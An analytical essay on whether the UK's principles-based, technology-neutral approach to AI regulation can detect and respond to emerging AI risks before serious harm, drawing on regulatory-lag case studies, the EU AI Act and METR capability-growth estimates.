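# Can principles-based regulation detect and respond to new AI risks in time?

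## What principles-based and technology-neutral regulation mean

Principles-based regulation sets broad duties for firms, such as a duty to treat customers fairly, and leaves them to work out how to comply. Technology-neutral law applies to conduct or its effects regardless of the technology involved, so the same law covers fraud by letter and fraud by chatbot. The United Kingdom governs artificial intelligence mainly by combining the two. It has no general AI statute and expects existing regulators to apply existing duties to new systems as they appear. The main attraction of a broad duty is that it does not go out of date when the technology changes, but its wording does not ensure that anyone will notice a new danger and act on it before people come to serious harm.

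Both ideas predate the current generation of AI. British financial regulators have used general principles since the early 1990s. Technology neutrality became established in European Union law through telecommunications, where lawmakers did not want to favour one kind of network over another.

### A rule and a principle applied to the same loan

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms behave, regulates the price of payday-type loans in two ways at once. One is a price cap, in force since January 2015. The FCA's *CONC 5A Cost cap for high-cost short-term credit*, a chapter of its rulebook, limits charges to 0.8% of the outstanding loan per day and default fees to £15 in total, and all charges together may never exceed the sum lent. A lender, a borrower and a judge can each calculate the limit for a given loan and get the same answer. Someone who borrows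 £100 for 30 days pays at most £24 in charges if she repays on time, and never owes more than £200 in total, however late she is.

The second instrument, the Consumer Duty, has been in force since July 2023 and sets no numerical limit. Its core is Principle 12 in the FCA's *PRIN 2 The Principles*, under which a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The FCA's *PRIN 2A.4 Consumer Duty* requires "fair value", meaning that what the customer pays is reasonable relative to the benefits. The firm that designs the product must assess this before marketing it, repeat the assessment regularly, and act if the product stops giving fair value. In guidance it revised in July 2026, the FCA (2024) told firms that the fair value requirement does not set a price or a level of profit, and that it wants them to use their own judgment.

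A lender charging 0.7% a day is under the cap but could still breach the duty, for instance if most of its customers repeatedly renew the loan and get little for the money. A lender might also design a product that falls just outside the definition of high-cost short-term credit, in which case the duty would still apply even though the cap would not.

Julia Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) sorts rules into three types by their wording. A bright-line rule has one simple criterion, usually a quantity. It is easy to apply, but it can fail to serve its purpose, and firms can engage in what Black calls creative compliance, keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its point. A principle states the purpose directly and is much harder to game, though applying it may take a great deal of judgment. A detailed rule lists conditions and exceptions to try to be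 both precise and well suited to its purpose, but any such list leaves gaps.

The loan cap began as the first type and has moved towards the third. The FCA can fit the cap's three numbers on a one-page graphic, but the rulebook chapter also has to cover refinanced loans, loans paid out in stages, fees to brokers in the lender's own group, and charges for extras such as transmitting the money. Most of these provisions stop lenders from avoiding the cap.

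Black argues that more precise rules are not always more certain, because past a certain point precision adds complexity and inconsistency, and that certainty depends on whether regulators, firms and tribunals share an understanding of what a norm requires. The FCA accepts that principles have a corresponding weakness, stating in *PRIN 2A.1 Application and purpose* that guidance on a principle "cannot exhaustively cover its implications". A duty set by a principle applies to a new kind of AI system from the first day, when there may be no shared understanding of what it requires.

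In practice, regulators mix the types. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, was the best-known advocate of principles-based regulation in the 2000s, but its handbook still ran to several thousand pages.

### Black's four forms

Principles in a rulebook do not guarantee any particular behaviour by the regulator, and for this reason Black separates four forms of principles-based regulation.

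- Formal: the rulebook contains general norms that express their own purpose and set out the fundamental obligations of everyone subject to them. How the regulator applies them is left open.
- Substantive: the regulator works in a principles-based way. It interprets norms by their purpose, discusses their application with firms, negotiates before it punishes, and examines firms' internal management.
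- Full: the formal and substantive forms occur together. Black thought the FSA had achieved this "to an extent".
- Polycentric: full principles-based regulation in which third parties also help to settle what the principles mean. Trade associations may write guidance, for example, or advisers may coach firms on compliance.

The substantive form can exist without the formal one. In 2004 British Columbia's legislature passed a principles-based securities law that never came into force. The province's securities commission changed its supervision methods anyway, delivering the approach, in Black's phrase, "without the principles".

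The distinction matters for any claim that a country's AI regime is flexible. A legislature can create formal flexibility with almost no effort, but substantive flexibility requires staff who can hold those discussions with firms and judge the results.

### Four neighbouring ideas

Out-Law News' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises* reports that the FCA calls itself "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused", three terms that can be mistaken for synonyms.

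Outcomes-based regulation judges firms by results and leaves the method to them. The required results may be vague ("good outcomes") or extremely exact. A hospital waiting-time target, for example, is a numerical outcome, and Black points to research on how British public services gamed such targets. Principles-based regimes usually define outcomes in qualitative terms, which are harder to game.

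Risk-based regulation concentrates duties or inspectors where harm is most likely or most severe. The FSA adopted it as a separate reform, two or three years before its push for principles. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is also risk-based. It bans some uses of AI and places heavy requirements on those it classes as high-risk, but few or none on most systems.

Light-touch regulation means little intervention, whereas a principles-based regulator can enforce a broad duty intrusively or hardly at all. The confusion between the two has a political history. In 2007 Charlie McCreevy, the EU commissioner responsible for financial markets, recommended "light touch" and principles-based regulation in the same sentence. Black's counterexample is the FSA's programme on treating customers fairly, which rested on a single principle, yet supervisors examined the whole life of a product, from design to what happened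 after the sale.

Technology neutrality concerns what a law covers and is independent of how precisely the law is worded. For example, a bank capital ratio requires a bank to hold capital of its own worth at least a fixed percentage of its assets, weighted by their riskiness. This rule is precise but names no technology. The FCA's Principle 4, that a firm "must maintain adequate financial resources", sets a similar requirement in broad terms, also without naming a technology. The AI Act names a technology in its title and contains both precise thresholds and very open duties.

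| | Names no technology | Names a technology |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Bank capital ratio | AI Act: stricter duties presumed for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations |
| Broad | Consumer Duty: good outcomes for retail customers | AI Act: manage the "reasonably foreseeable risks" of high-risk systems |

A legislature could write a broad duty for AI developers, or a precise limit that applies to every industry. An argument against rigid rules is therefore not, by itself, an argument against laws about AI.

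### What technology neutrality can do to keep law up to date

A "future-proof" law can mean one that stays relevant without constant amendment or one that does not hinder future inventions. These aims can conflict, because the first favours a law that covers new inventions and the second favours one that leaves them alone. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, by Atte Ojanen (2025), is mainly about the first aim. Ojanen read nine policy documents connected with the AI Act, including the final text, and asked how technology neutrality affected the Act's scope, its capacity to anticipate risks and the durability of its enforcement.

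Technology neutrality helped the Act cover new techniques but failed to prepare it for general-purpose models. The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition favours no technique, so it can take in methods that nobody has yet invented. But the European Commission's 2021 proposal attached most duties to particular uses, for example in education or policing. In late 2022 ChatGPT appeared, along with a wave of general-purpose models that had no particular use. Lawmakers had to add duties for the models themselves, with stricter ones for the largest. France, Germany and Italy initially objected to this two-tier scheme on grounds of neutrality, saying that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such".

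Ojanen concludes that the Act would have been severely out of date without these additions. He focuses on whether a provision widens or narrows the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what a regulator has power over. A technology-specific clause can widen it.

Specific clauses also become outdated. The stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but Ojanen notes that developers have since produced capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1, with comparatively little computing power. The drafters partly anticipated this problem. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal instrument that does not require a new law. It can also add uses to the high-risk list, though only within areas already on it. The Act's durability therefore depends in good part on its amendment procedures, which a law can have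 whether or not it is technology-neutral.

Technology neutrality helped less with anticipating risks. The Act leaves technical methods open, and private standards bodies, in which industry has strong influence, largely fill in the details for high-risk systems. Providers of many such systems then assess themselves against the standards. Ojanen warns that regimes which depend on companies' own risk reports give those companies a reason to under-report. The duty to manage "reasonably foreseeable risks" also leaves out risks that can't reasonably be foreseen, and catching these depends largely on monitoring after release. He sees regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials before a system reaches the market, as a positive feature.

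Flexibility also weakens democratic control. Open wording leaves decisions to agencies, courts and standards bodies, and easy amendment allows the law to change without parliamentary debate. Some legal scholars therefore prefer technology-specific statutes, which legislatures have to revisit.

This is an analysis of texts, and Ojanen describes the Act's staying power as a potential that depends on enforcement. But it shows that neutral drafting failed to keep a major AI law current even until its adoption. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, a 2025 article in the Network Law Review, goes further and rejects the whole ambition of future-proofing because AI develops through emergent properties that cannot be predicted. That seems too strong if the aim is only to keep a law amendable, but it is a good objection to relying on any fixed wording, neutral or specific.

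### The United Kingdom's five principles

Britain chose the other route. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper of March 2023, proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new legislation. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply within their own fields:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life, with continual assessment of the risks.
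- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses an AI system, and how it reaches decisions, to a degree that suits the risk.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight and clear lines of responsibility.
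- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

The government explained in the white paper, under the heading "Regulating the use – not the technology", that a chatbot for an online clothes shop should not face the same regulation as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. It also defined AI by two characteristics rather than by technique. The first is adaptivity, because trained systems can develop abilities that their programmers did not envisage. The second is autonomy, because some systems make decisions without a person's continuing control. The government argued that this definition would future-proof the framework against unanticipated technologies.

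The principles are addressed to regulators and have no statutory force, and the white paper acknowledged that they create no new rights or routes to redress. A bank that uses AI unfairly must still answer for it under the Consumer Duty or equality law, as it would have before 2023. The government expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the framework worked without one. Later government guidance said that parts of it might not apply to "technology agnostic" regulators whose existing frameworks already cover AI adequately. The FCA takes that position and plans no extra rules for AI.

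In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The same month, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, listed gaps in protection and uncertain legal liability among the problems with existing law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported in December that ministers nevertheless intend to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation.

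*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that the government proposed in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It would target AI by name, which the regime otherwise avoids doing.

### AI agents, frontier models and emergent risks

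Regulation by use works best when a system has a settled use and a person is responsible for each decision. Frontier models and AI agents fit these conditions poorly. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available, and a hospital, a bank and a hacker may all use it at the same time. An AI agent is a system that takes actions with tools or accounts, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, an agent might compare savings accounts and then move its owner's money.

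An emergent risk is a hazard that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. It can arise in three ways.

The first is a new capability. Suppose a new version of a model can find and exploit flaws in banking software that earlier versions could not. The upgrade creates a danger even if nobody changes what they use the model for.

A new use can create a hazard even if the model doesn't change. The white paper observes that a chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from the same technology giving medical advice. If enough people start to ask the summariser about their symptoms, a low-risk product becomes a high-risk one, possibly without any decision by the company that sells it.

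The third source is interaction between systems that are each acceptable alone. For example, thousands of savings agents running on the same model could read the same rumour about a bank and withdraw their owners' deposits within minutes. Each agent would have done its job, and an inspection of any one of them would have found nothing wrong.

Finance faced a similar problem on a small scale before modern AI. Black recounts how five traders at Citigroup in London used an electronic program to place sell orders for government bonds across several European markets at the same time. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds and bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices. At least one market closed, and disruption elsewhere lasted for days. The trades broke no specific rule, because no rule-maker had imagined them. In June 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took back £9.96 million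 in profit, relying only on two principles, which required due care and adequate control of risk. The FSA could not have acted if it had only had specific rules. The principles let it punish Citigroup for the trades, but only after the markets had been damaged.

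## What "in time" means and how long regulation usually takes

The FSA fined Citigroup about ten months after the bond trades, which is quick for an enforcement case but was too late to prevent the damage. Whether a regulator acts in time depends on how soon the harm occurs as well as how fast the regulator responds.

### Three lags and a deadline

A timely response binds firms before the hazard does serious or irreversible harm. Three delays use up the time available. The recognition lag runs from the hazard's appearance to the regulator's knowing of it, the decision lag from that point to the decision to act, and the implementation lag from the decision to a measure that binds firms in practice. Economists divide the delays in monetary and budget policy in much the same way. If R, D and I are the three lags, and T is the time from the hazard's appearance to serious harm, the response is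 in time when

R + D + I < T

Nobody knows T in advance, and some harms have no single date. Problem debt builds up gradually, so a late rule still protects later borrowers. But a bank failure or the theft of a million medical records is a single event, and a rule adopted a month later doesn't help the people already harmed.

A broad principle mainly shortens the implementation lag. The duty already binds every firm inside the regulatory perimeter, so nobody has to draft, consult on and phase in a new rule. It can also shorten the decision lag, because the regulator does not have to ask a legislature for new powers. But officials must still decide whether the conduct breaches the duty, and they may hesitate even when they have the power and the information to act, as British regulators did over mortgage lending before 2008.

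The wording of a duty does little to shorten the recognition lag. A regulator can't apply a principle to a hazard it hasn't heard of, and in 2026 AI developers sometimes disclosed incidents involving their agents months after the event. A principle also doesn't help with a firm outside the regulatory perimeter, because the firm has no duty that the regulator can enforce until the law changes.

### What studies of regulatory delay have found

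David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology while it is young but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a royal commission in the 1900s that thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Collingridge's dilemma means that a regulator who accepts a long recognition lag to be sure of the facts will probably also face a longer implementation lag. He recommended preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

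Gary Marchant, an American law professor, gave the gap between the pace of technology and the pace of law its usual name, the "pacing problem", in work published in 2011. He argued that many legal frameworks assume a static technology, and also that legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower to adjust. He relied on examples, not a measured series of delays. *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001, gives longer histories in fourteen case studies. A British factory inspector warned of harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999. At least after the first few decades, the delay was not due to a failure to recognise the harm. But the agency chose its cases because action had come late, so they do not show how long a typical response takes.

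The best evidence on how long regulation takes is *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, completed between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took seven years and nine months on average to complete a standard. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years, the longest being for a standard on scaffolding. GAO counted from when OSHA first announced work on a standard, so these figures leave out all of the recognition lag and probably part of the decision lag.

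Experts and officials gave GAO three main reasons for the delays: procedural requirements that had increased since 1980, shifting priorities, and unusually strict review by the courts. OSHA must show, industry by industry, that a standard is technically and economically feasible. Working quickly on one hazard could also delay work on others. OSHA finished its ergonomics standard, which Congress later overturned, a year after proposing it, but the work took nearly 50 full-time staff, compared with five for a typical standard.

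GAO's figures only partly support Marchant's claim that institutions are slowing. The average time to issue a standard was 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, and GAO saw no clear trend. The number of standards issued did fall, from 24 in the 1980s to 10 in the 2000s.

Standards were finished faster when Congress or the courts set deadlines. The nine standards with deadlines, out of 58, took 55 months on average, which implies about 100 months for the rest. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of deadlines, because Congress also excused at least three of the nine from ordinary procedures.

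The same study also covers a broad principle, the clause that requires American employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA can enforce this clause where no specific standard exists, without years of rulemaking. It did so against Walmart after a crowd of about 2,000 shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008. But OSHA must prove that the industry recognises the hazard, and officials told GAO that the clause is not always usable "when a hazard is just emerging". So the principle removes most of the implementation lag once people know about a danger, but it is weakest while the danger is new.

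In urgent cases, OSHA can also issue an emergency standard that binds employers at once, provided that workers face grave danger and the standard is necessary to protect them. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down all or part of five. One of the five would have lowered the limit on asbestos exposure. OSHA estimated that six months of the lower limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. As of GAO's report, OSHA had issued no emergency standard since 1983. The federal mine safety agency has a similar power and had issued five emergency standards since 1987 without a legal challenge. It regulates one industry, and its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year.

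Harm can occur during the lag, as in a case described in a statement published by the US Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labour. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recommended in 2006 that OSHA write a rule on explosive dust. Two years later, with the rulemaking stalled, sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. OSHA already knew of the hazard, so the delay was in deciding on a response and implementing it.

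### Buy-now-pay-later credit, 2021 to 2026

British regulators face fewer of these procedural hurdles, and the FCA can write rules quickly for firms within its remit. But buy-now-pay-later credit, where the lender pays the shop and the customer repays the lender in interest-free instalments, was outside that remit. The FCA's *PS26/1* (2026) explains that the law exempted interest-free credit repayable within 12 months in 12 or fewer instalments.

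The buy now, pay later market grew from £0.06 billion in 2017 to over £13 billion in 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026). In February 2021 Christopher Woolard, a former interim head of the FCA, published a review of unsecured credit that called for urgent regulation. He put the market at £2.7 billion in 2020, nearly four times its size a year earlier. The government immediately said it would legislate.

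| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Woolard Review calls for regulation and the government agrees |
| October 2021 | Government opens its first consultation |
| February 2023 | Government publishes draft legislation, then lets it stall |
| October 2024 | A new government consults again |
| 14 July 2025 | Government makes the legislation |
| 18 July to 26 September 2025 | FCA consults on its rules |
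| 11 February 2026 | FCA publishes final rules |
| 15 July 2026 | Regulation begins |

Regulation began 65 months after the review. Legislation took the first 53 months, and the last 12 were for the FCA to write its rules and firms to prepare. The FCA opened its consultation four days after the government made the legislation (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) and had final rules in under seven months. OSHA took an average of 39 months for the comparable stage, from proposed to final rule.

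The division of the 65 months depends on what counts as a decision. It seems better to date the decision to July 2025 than to February 2021, when the government announced its intention, because the announcement committed nobody and ministers later let the draft law lapse. The July 2025 date makes the decision lag by far the longest of the three, while the earlier date would make it almost nil and the implementation lag more than five years. Wiggin's *Buy Now Pay Later* (2026) reports that in late 2024, more than three and a half years after first agreeing to act, the government spoke of the need to "act with urgency".

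The Consumer Duty took effect during this period but did not apply to these loans for another three years. Payment Expert's *UK BNPL regulation* (2026) lists the duty, affordability checks and access to the Financial Ombudsman among the protections that regulation brought in July 2026 to a market that 11 million adults use.

General law helped in part. In February 2022 the FCA used the Consumer Rights Act, which covers unfair contract terms in any trade, to persuade four large lenders to change their contracts. But it could not use that Act to make them check whether a borrower could afford to repay.

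Regulation came too late for people who had already taken on debts that a proper check would have prevented, but it was in time for future borrowers. The delay does not seem to have set off a wider financial crisis. The hazard was slow and visible, and both main parties wanted to regulate it. A five-year lag was tolerable in this case, but might not be with a faster-moving hazard.

### An objection to the idea of a race

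In *Recurring Dilemmas*, a 2007 article, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues that "law lags technology" misdescribes the problem, because the image of a race implies that every invention needs a matching statute. Most do not, since contract, negligence and criminal law apply to them from the first day. She separates four difficulties that technological change can cause. Society may want new rules for a new kind of conduct. It may be unclear how existing rules apply. Existing rules may cover too much or too little, because they were written for other circumstances. A rule may become obsolete, because the conduct it governs has died out or the reason for it has gone.

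Buy-now-pay-later fits her account well. The law explicitly exempted short interest-free credit, and the exemption also covered arrangements such as employers' season-ticket loans. Lenders then used it to build a mass-market business. The exemption now covered too much, and narrowing it meant choosing which loans should stay exempt. According to the FCA's *Regulating Buy Now Pay Later (BNPL)*, the new regime regulates a loan only if the lender and the supplier of the goods are different parties, so a shop that offers the same terms itself remains exempt.

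Her objection is strong against any study that measures delay from the date of an invention. By that measure, the law on aircraft or email was "late" for years in which nobody needed it. The objection is weaker against a study that measures from the appearance of a hazard to serious harm, because a delay in which no harm occurs then does not count as a failure. It also suggests asking, before measuring any lag in AI law, whether a given hazard needs a new rule, a clearer reading of an old one, or a change to the perimeter.

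### How far AI moves during a regulatory lag

Writers on AI policy tend to assert that regulation lags behind AI without measuring the lag. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025), for example, bases a framework for choosing policy instruments on the premise that AI moves faster than policymaking. The EU's AI Act allows a rough measurement. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The recognition lag was close to zero because ChatGPT drew wide attention immediately, and the legislation was already in progress.

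The best-known measure of AI progress in the meantime comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and estimates how long the tasks that an agent completes half the time take the professionals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this "time horizon" measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, the month the EU duties began, had a horizon of 214 minutes, about 61 times as long.

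If ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a lag of L months. With a six-month doubling time and a 24-month lag, ability doubles four times, which is 16-fold growth. Published doubling times vary with the period and the tasks. METR found 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days counting from 2023, and 89 days counting from 2024.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. It estimates a doubling time of about four months for tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time, based on METR's data since late 2024. The table applies three of these rates to three lags.

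| Lag | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (FCA consultation to final rules on buy-now-pay-later) | 2-fold | 3-fold | 5-fold |
| 12 months (legislation to start of regulation) | 4-fold | 8-fold | 17-fold |
| 24 months | 13-fold | 64-fold | about 300-fold |

Over the full 65 months, the formula yields multiples in the thousands or more, but these are not usable forecasts because doubling times change over a period that long. AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. For a two-year lag, that revision raises the expected growth from 8-fold to about 34-fold. Two newer models then beat both trends.

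The rate may still be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading developer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities there have advanced at roughly twice the earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. The estimate is also for a general index of capability, which task length may not track exactly. If it did, the doubling time for task length would halve, and growth over the same lag would be 256-fold instead of 16-fold.

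Several critics dispute what these multiples mean, though fewer dispute that growth is fast. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold gain from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a good part of the 61-fold rise between GPT-4 and GPT-5 falls in the easier range. They don't challenge the exponential trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

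A doubling time can also be short because success rates barely fall as tasks get longer. A slight improvement then greatly increases the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate, without much additional automation. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reports a doubling every 2.7 months on tasks drawn from the labour market, but favours tracking success rates instead.

The most direct challenge comes from the writer Ramez Naam, who used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times those achieved inside OpenAI and 41 times those achieved inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. Four months is a short period, but a regulator concerned with harm in ordinary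 workplaces should give this evidence some weight. For hazards such as hacking, where an attacker can retry a well-defined task many times, METR's benchmark is probably the better guide.

The most useful quantity for judging timing is how much warning a trend gives before models reach a dangerous level. If models can now manage tasks of length h, a hazard begins at length H, and task length doubles every d months, the warning time is d × log₂(H/h) months. Suppose that the dangerous tasks take an expert 16 hours and that the doubling time is four months. A regulator with a total lag of 24 months must then start six doublings earlier, when models can manage only 15-minute tasks. As in Collingridge's dilemma, the hazard would look remote at that stage, and few people would support a costly rule against it. An error of 2.3 times in the measured task length shifts the date by only about five months,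 so uncertainty about the doubling time matters more.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they grow. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on its current set of tasks.

### When it pays to wait

Regulators may sometimes do better to wait, because an early rule could target the wrong feature of a technology, impose costs for a danger that never appears, or entrench the firms that can afford to comply. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping an option open has value when a decision is hard to undo and better information is on the way. This favours delay when a rule would make firms spend money they can't recover, but it favours acting early when waiting could allow irreversible harm.

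A small calculation shows how the two balance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hazard is real, that a real hazard does harm of 100, and that a rule costing 10 prevents it. Acting now costs 10 for certain. Doing nothing, ever, costs 20 on average. The regulator can also wait until it learns whether the hazard is real, and regulate only if it is. Let q be the chance that a real harm lands before the rule does. Waiting then costs

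0.2 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 2 + 18q

The 2 is the expected cost of a rule adopted only in the one case in five that needs it, and the 18q is the expected harm from being late. Waiting is better than acting now if 2 + 18q is less than 10, which is true when q is below about 44%. A regulator can therefore be right to wait even when the risk of being late is substantial, provided that the harm is limited and that waiting settles whether the rule is needed.

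Longer lags raise q. If a real harm is equally likely to strike in any given month, q stays below 44% as long as the total lag is less than about 0.6 of the average time to harm. If that average is three years, the regulator has 21 months to learn and to get a rule into force. If the total lag were 65 months, as it was for buy-now-pay-later, waiting would be worthwhile only for harms that take nine years or more to arrive on average. If AI grows more capable each month, the risk will tend to rise during the wait, which shortens the safe period.

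How often warnings prove false also matters, because the 20% in the example is an assumption. The second volume of *Late lessons*, published in 2013, reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and found only four clear cases. Many of the others concerned real risks, or risks that scientists were still debating. The sample can't provide a general rate, but it suggests that people often call a warning false before the question is settled.

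Regulators also have a middle option between full action and waiting. Jonathan Wiener, an American legal scholar, has long argued for adaptive regulation, in which an authority adopts a measure early and commits to revising it as evidence comes in. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this as the default for emerging technologies, with periodic reviews and step-by-step updating. Its reasons are that information is scarce at the start, the technology keeps changing, some outcomes may be extreme, and firms react to rules, for instance by getting around them.

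In the example, suppose that the regulator can repeal the rule if the hazard turns out not to be real, and that repeal cuts the rule's cost from 10 to 4. Acting now then costs 5.2 on average, and waiting is better only if q is below about 18%. This gain depends on the regulator repealing rules that prove unnecessary. GAO noted that the workplace safety statute does not require OSHA to review its standards periodically, and that most of the standards OSHA adopted from industry bodies in the early 1970s had never changed.

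Extreme outcomes weaken the case for waiting the most. If the harm in the original example were 1,000 instead of 100, the loss from waiting would be 2 + 198q, and waiting would be the better choice only if q were below about 4%. For such hazards, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends specifying the extreme outcomes first and using scenarios to plan for them before they appear.

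## The argument that principles answer new risks faster than rules

Long lags make waiting dangerous, and supporters of principles argue that a broad duty removes much of the lag. Black sets out the four reasons the FSA gave in 2007 for relying more on principles: detailed rules had failed to prevent abuses such as the mis-selling of financial products, principles would last longer in a changing market, senior managers would find them easier to understand, and firms would attend to the purpose of a requirement as well as its letter. Durability matters most for AI. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this reason to frontier models. They argue that rules for an emerging technology need frequent updates, which can be difficult to make, while principles need fewer.

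As an argument about speed, the case has four premises:

1. A broad duty covers a new hazard from the day the hazard appears.
2. Firms know their own systems best and will apply the duty to them sensibly.
3. If a firm does not, the regulator will find out.
4. The regulator can then enforce the duty or issue guidance, without waiting for new law.

If all four are true, firms deal with many hazards before the regulator has heard of them, and the regulator can deal with the rest quickly. If firms don't apply the duty sensibly, the response to new hazards depends entirely on the regulator.

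### Who the duty binds

The Citigroup case supports the first premise, since the FSA's principles covered bond trades that nobody had foreseen. But the FSA already regulated Citigroup, and even a broad duty binds only those the law places under it. British financial principles have had this limit from the start. The Securities and Investments Board issued the first ten in 1992, when it shared the regulation of finance with several industry bodies. According to Black, the Board could apply them to every authorised firm only because the government agreed to change the legislation, mainly to settle a power struggle between the Board and the other bodies.

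The same limit now applies to general-purpose chatbots. Suppose a woman asks her bank's chatbot whether to move her pension into cash. The bank owes her the Consumer Duty, and if the answer harms her she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman. She then asks a general-purpose chatbot, which may run on the same model. The bank's duty doesn't bind that chatbot's developer. Financial regulation covers firms that carry on particular activities, and the developer of a chatbot that answers questions about everything may not be one of them.

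*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that the FCA's board commissioned, reports that about 26% of people already trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, with limited awareness that the formal routes to redress will not apply. Only 9% of consumers use traditional advice.

Defenders of the British approach can fairly reply that detailed rules have the same limit, since a precise rule on pension advice by banks would not bind an AI developer either. Mills finds that the overall framework "remains sound". The firms and others who responded to the review wanted to know how to apply it to AI, not to change it. Mills helped build the Consumer Duty, so is not a disinterested judge, but the finding is plausible for firms inside the regulatory perimeter. For those outside, the review's first priority recommendation is to "secure and adapt"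 the perimeter.

The duty may still reach an AI developer indirectly, because a bank has to answer for the models it buys and can demand safeguards in the contract. But Mills expects banks to become dependent on a few suppliers with market power, which would weaken their bargaining position. Nobody would be negotiating for the woman who went straight to the general chatbot. For her, the first premise is false until someone extends the regulatory perimeter to cover it. Legislation to do that for buy-now-pay-later credit took 53 months.

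### What firms do with a duty they have to interpret

AI developers know things about their systems that no regulator knows. Schuett and colleagues point out that developers employ many of the world's leading AI safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to the models. But a firm also has to know what a duty means and want to meet it in order to apply it sensibly.

An AI agent that moves customers' savings between accounts might earn most of them a better rate, but occasionally move money that someone needs for a mortgage payment the next day. The Consumer Duty requires good outcomes, but the firm, its lawyers and the FCA could all disagree about how many missed payments that allows. Financial firms complained about similar uncertainty to the House of Commons Treasury Committee during its inquiry into AI.

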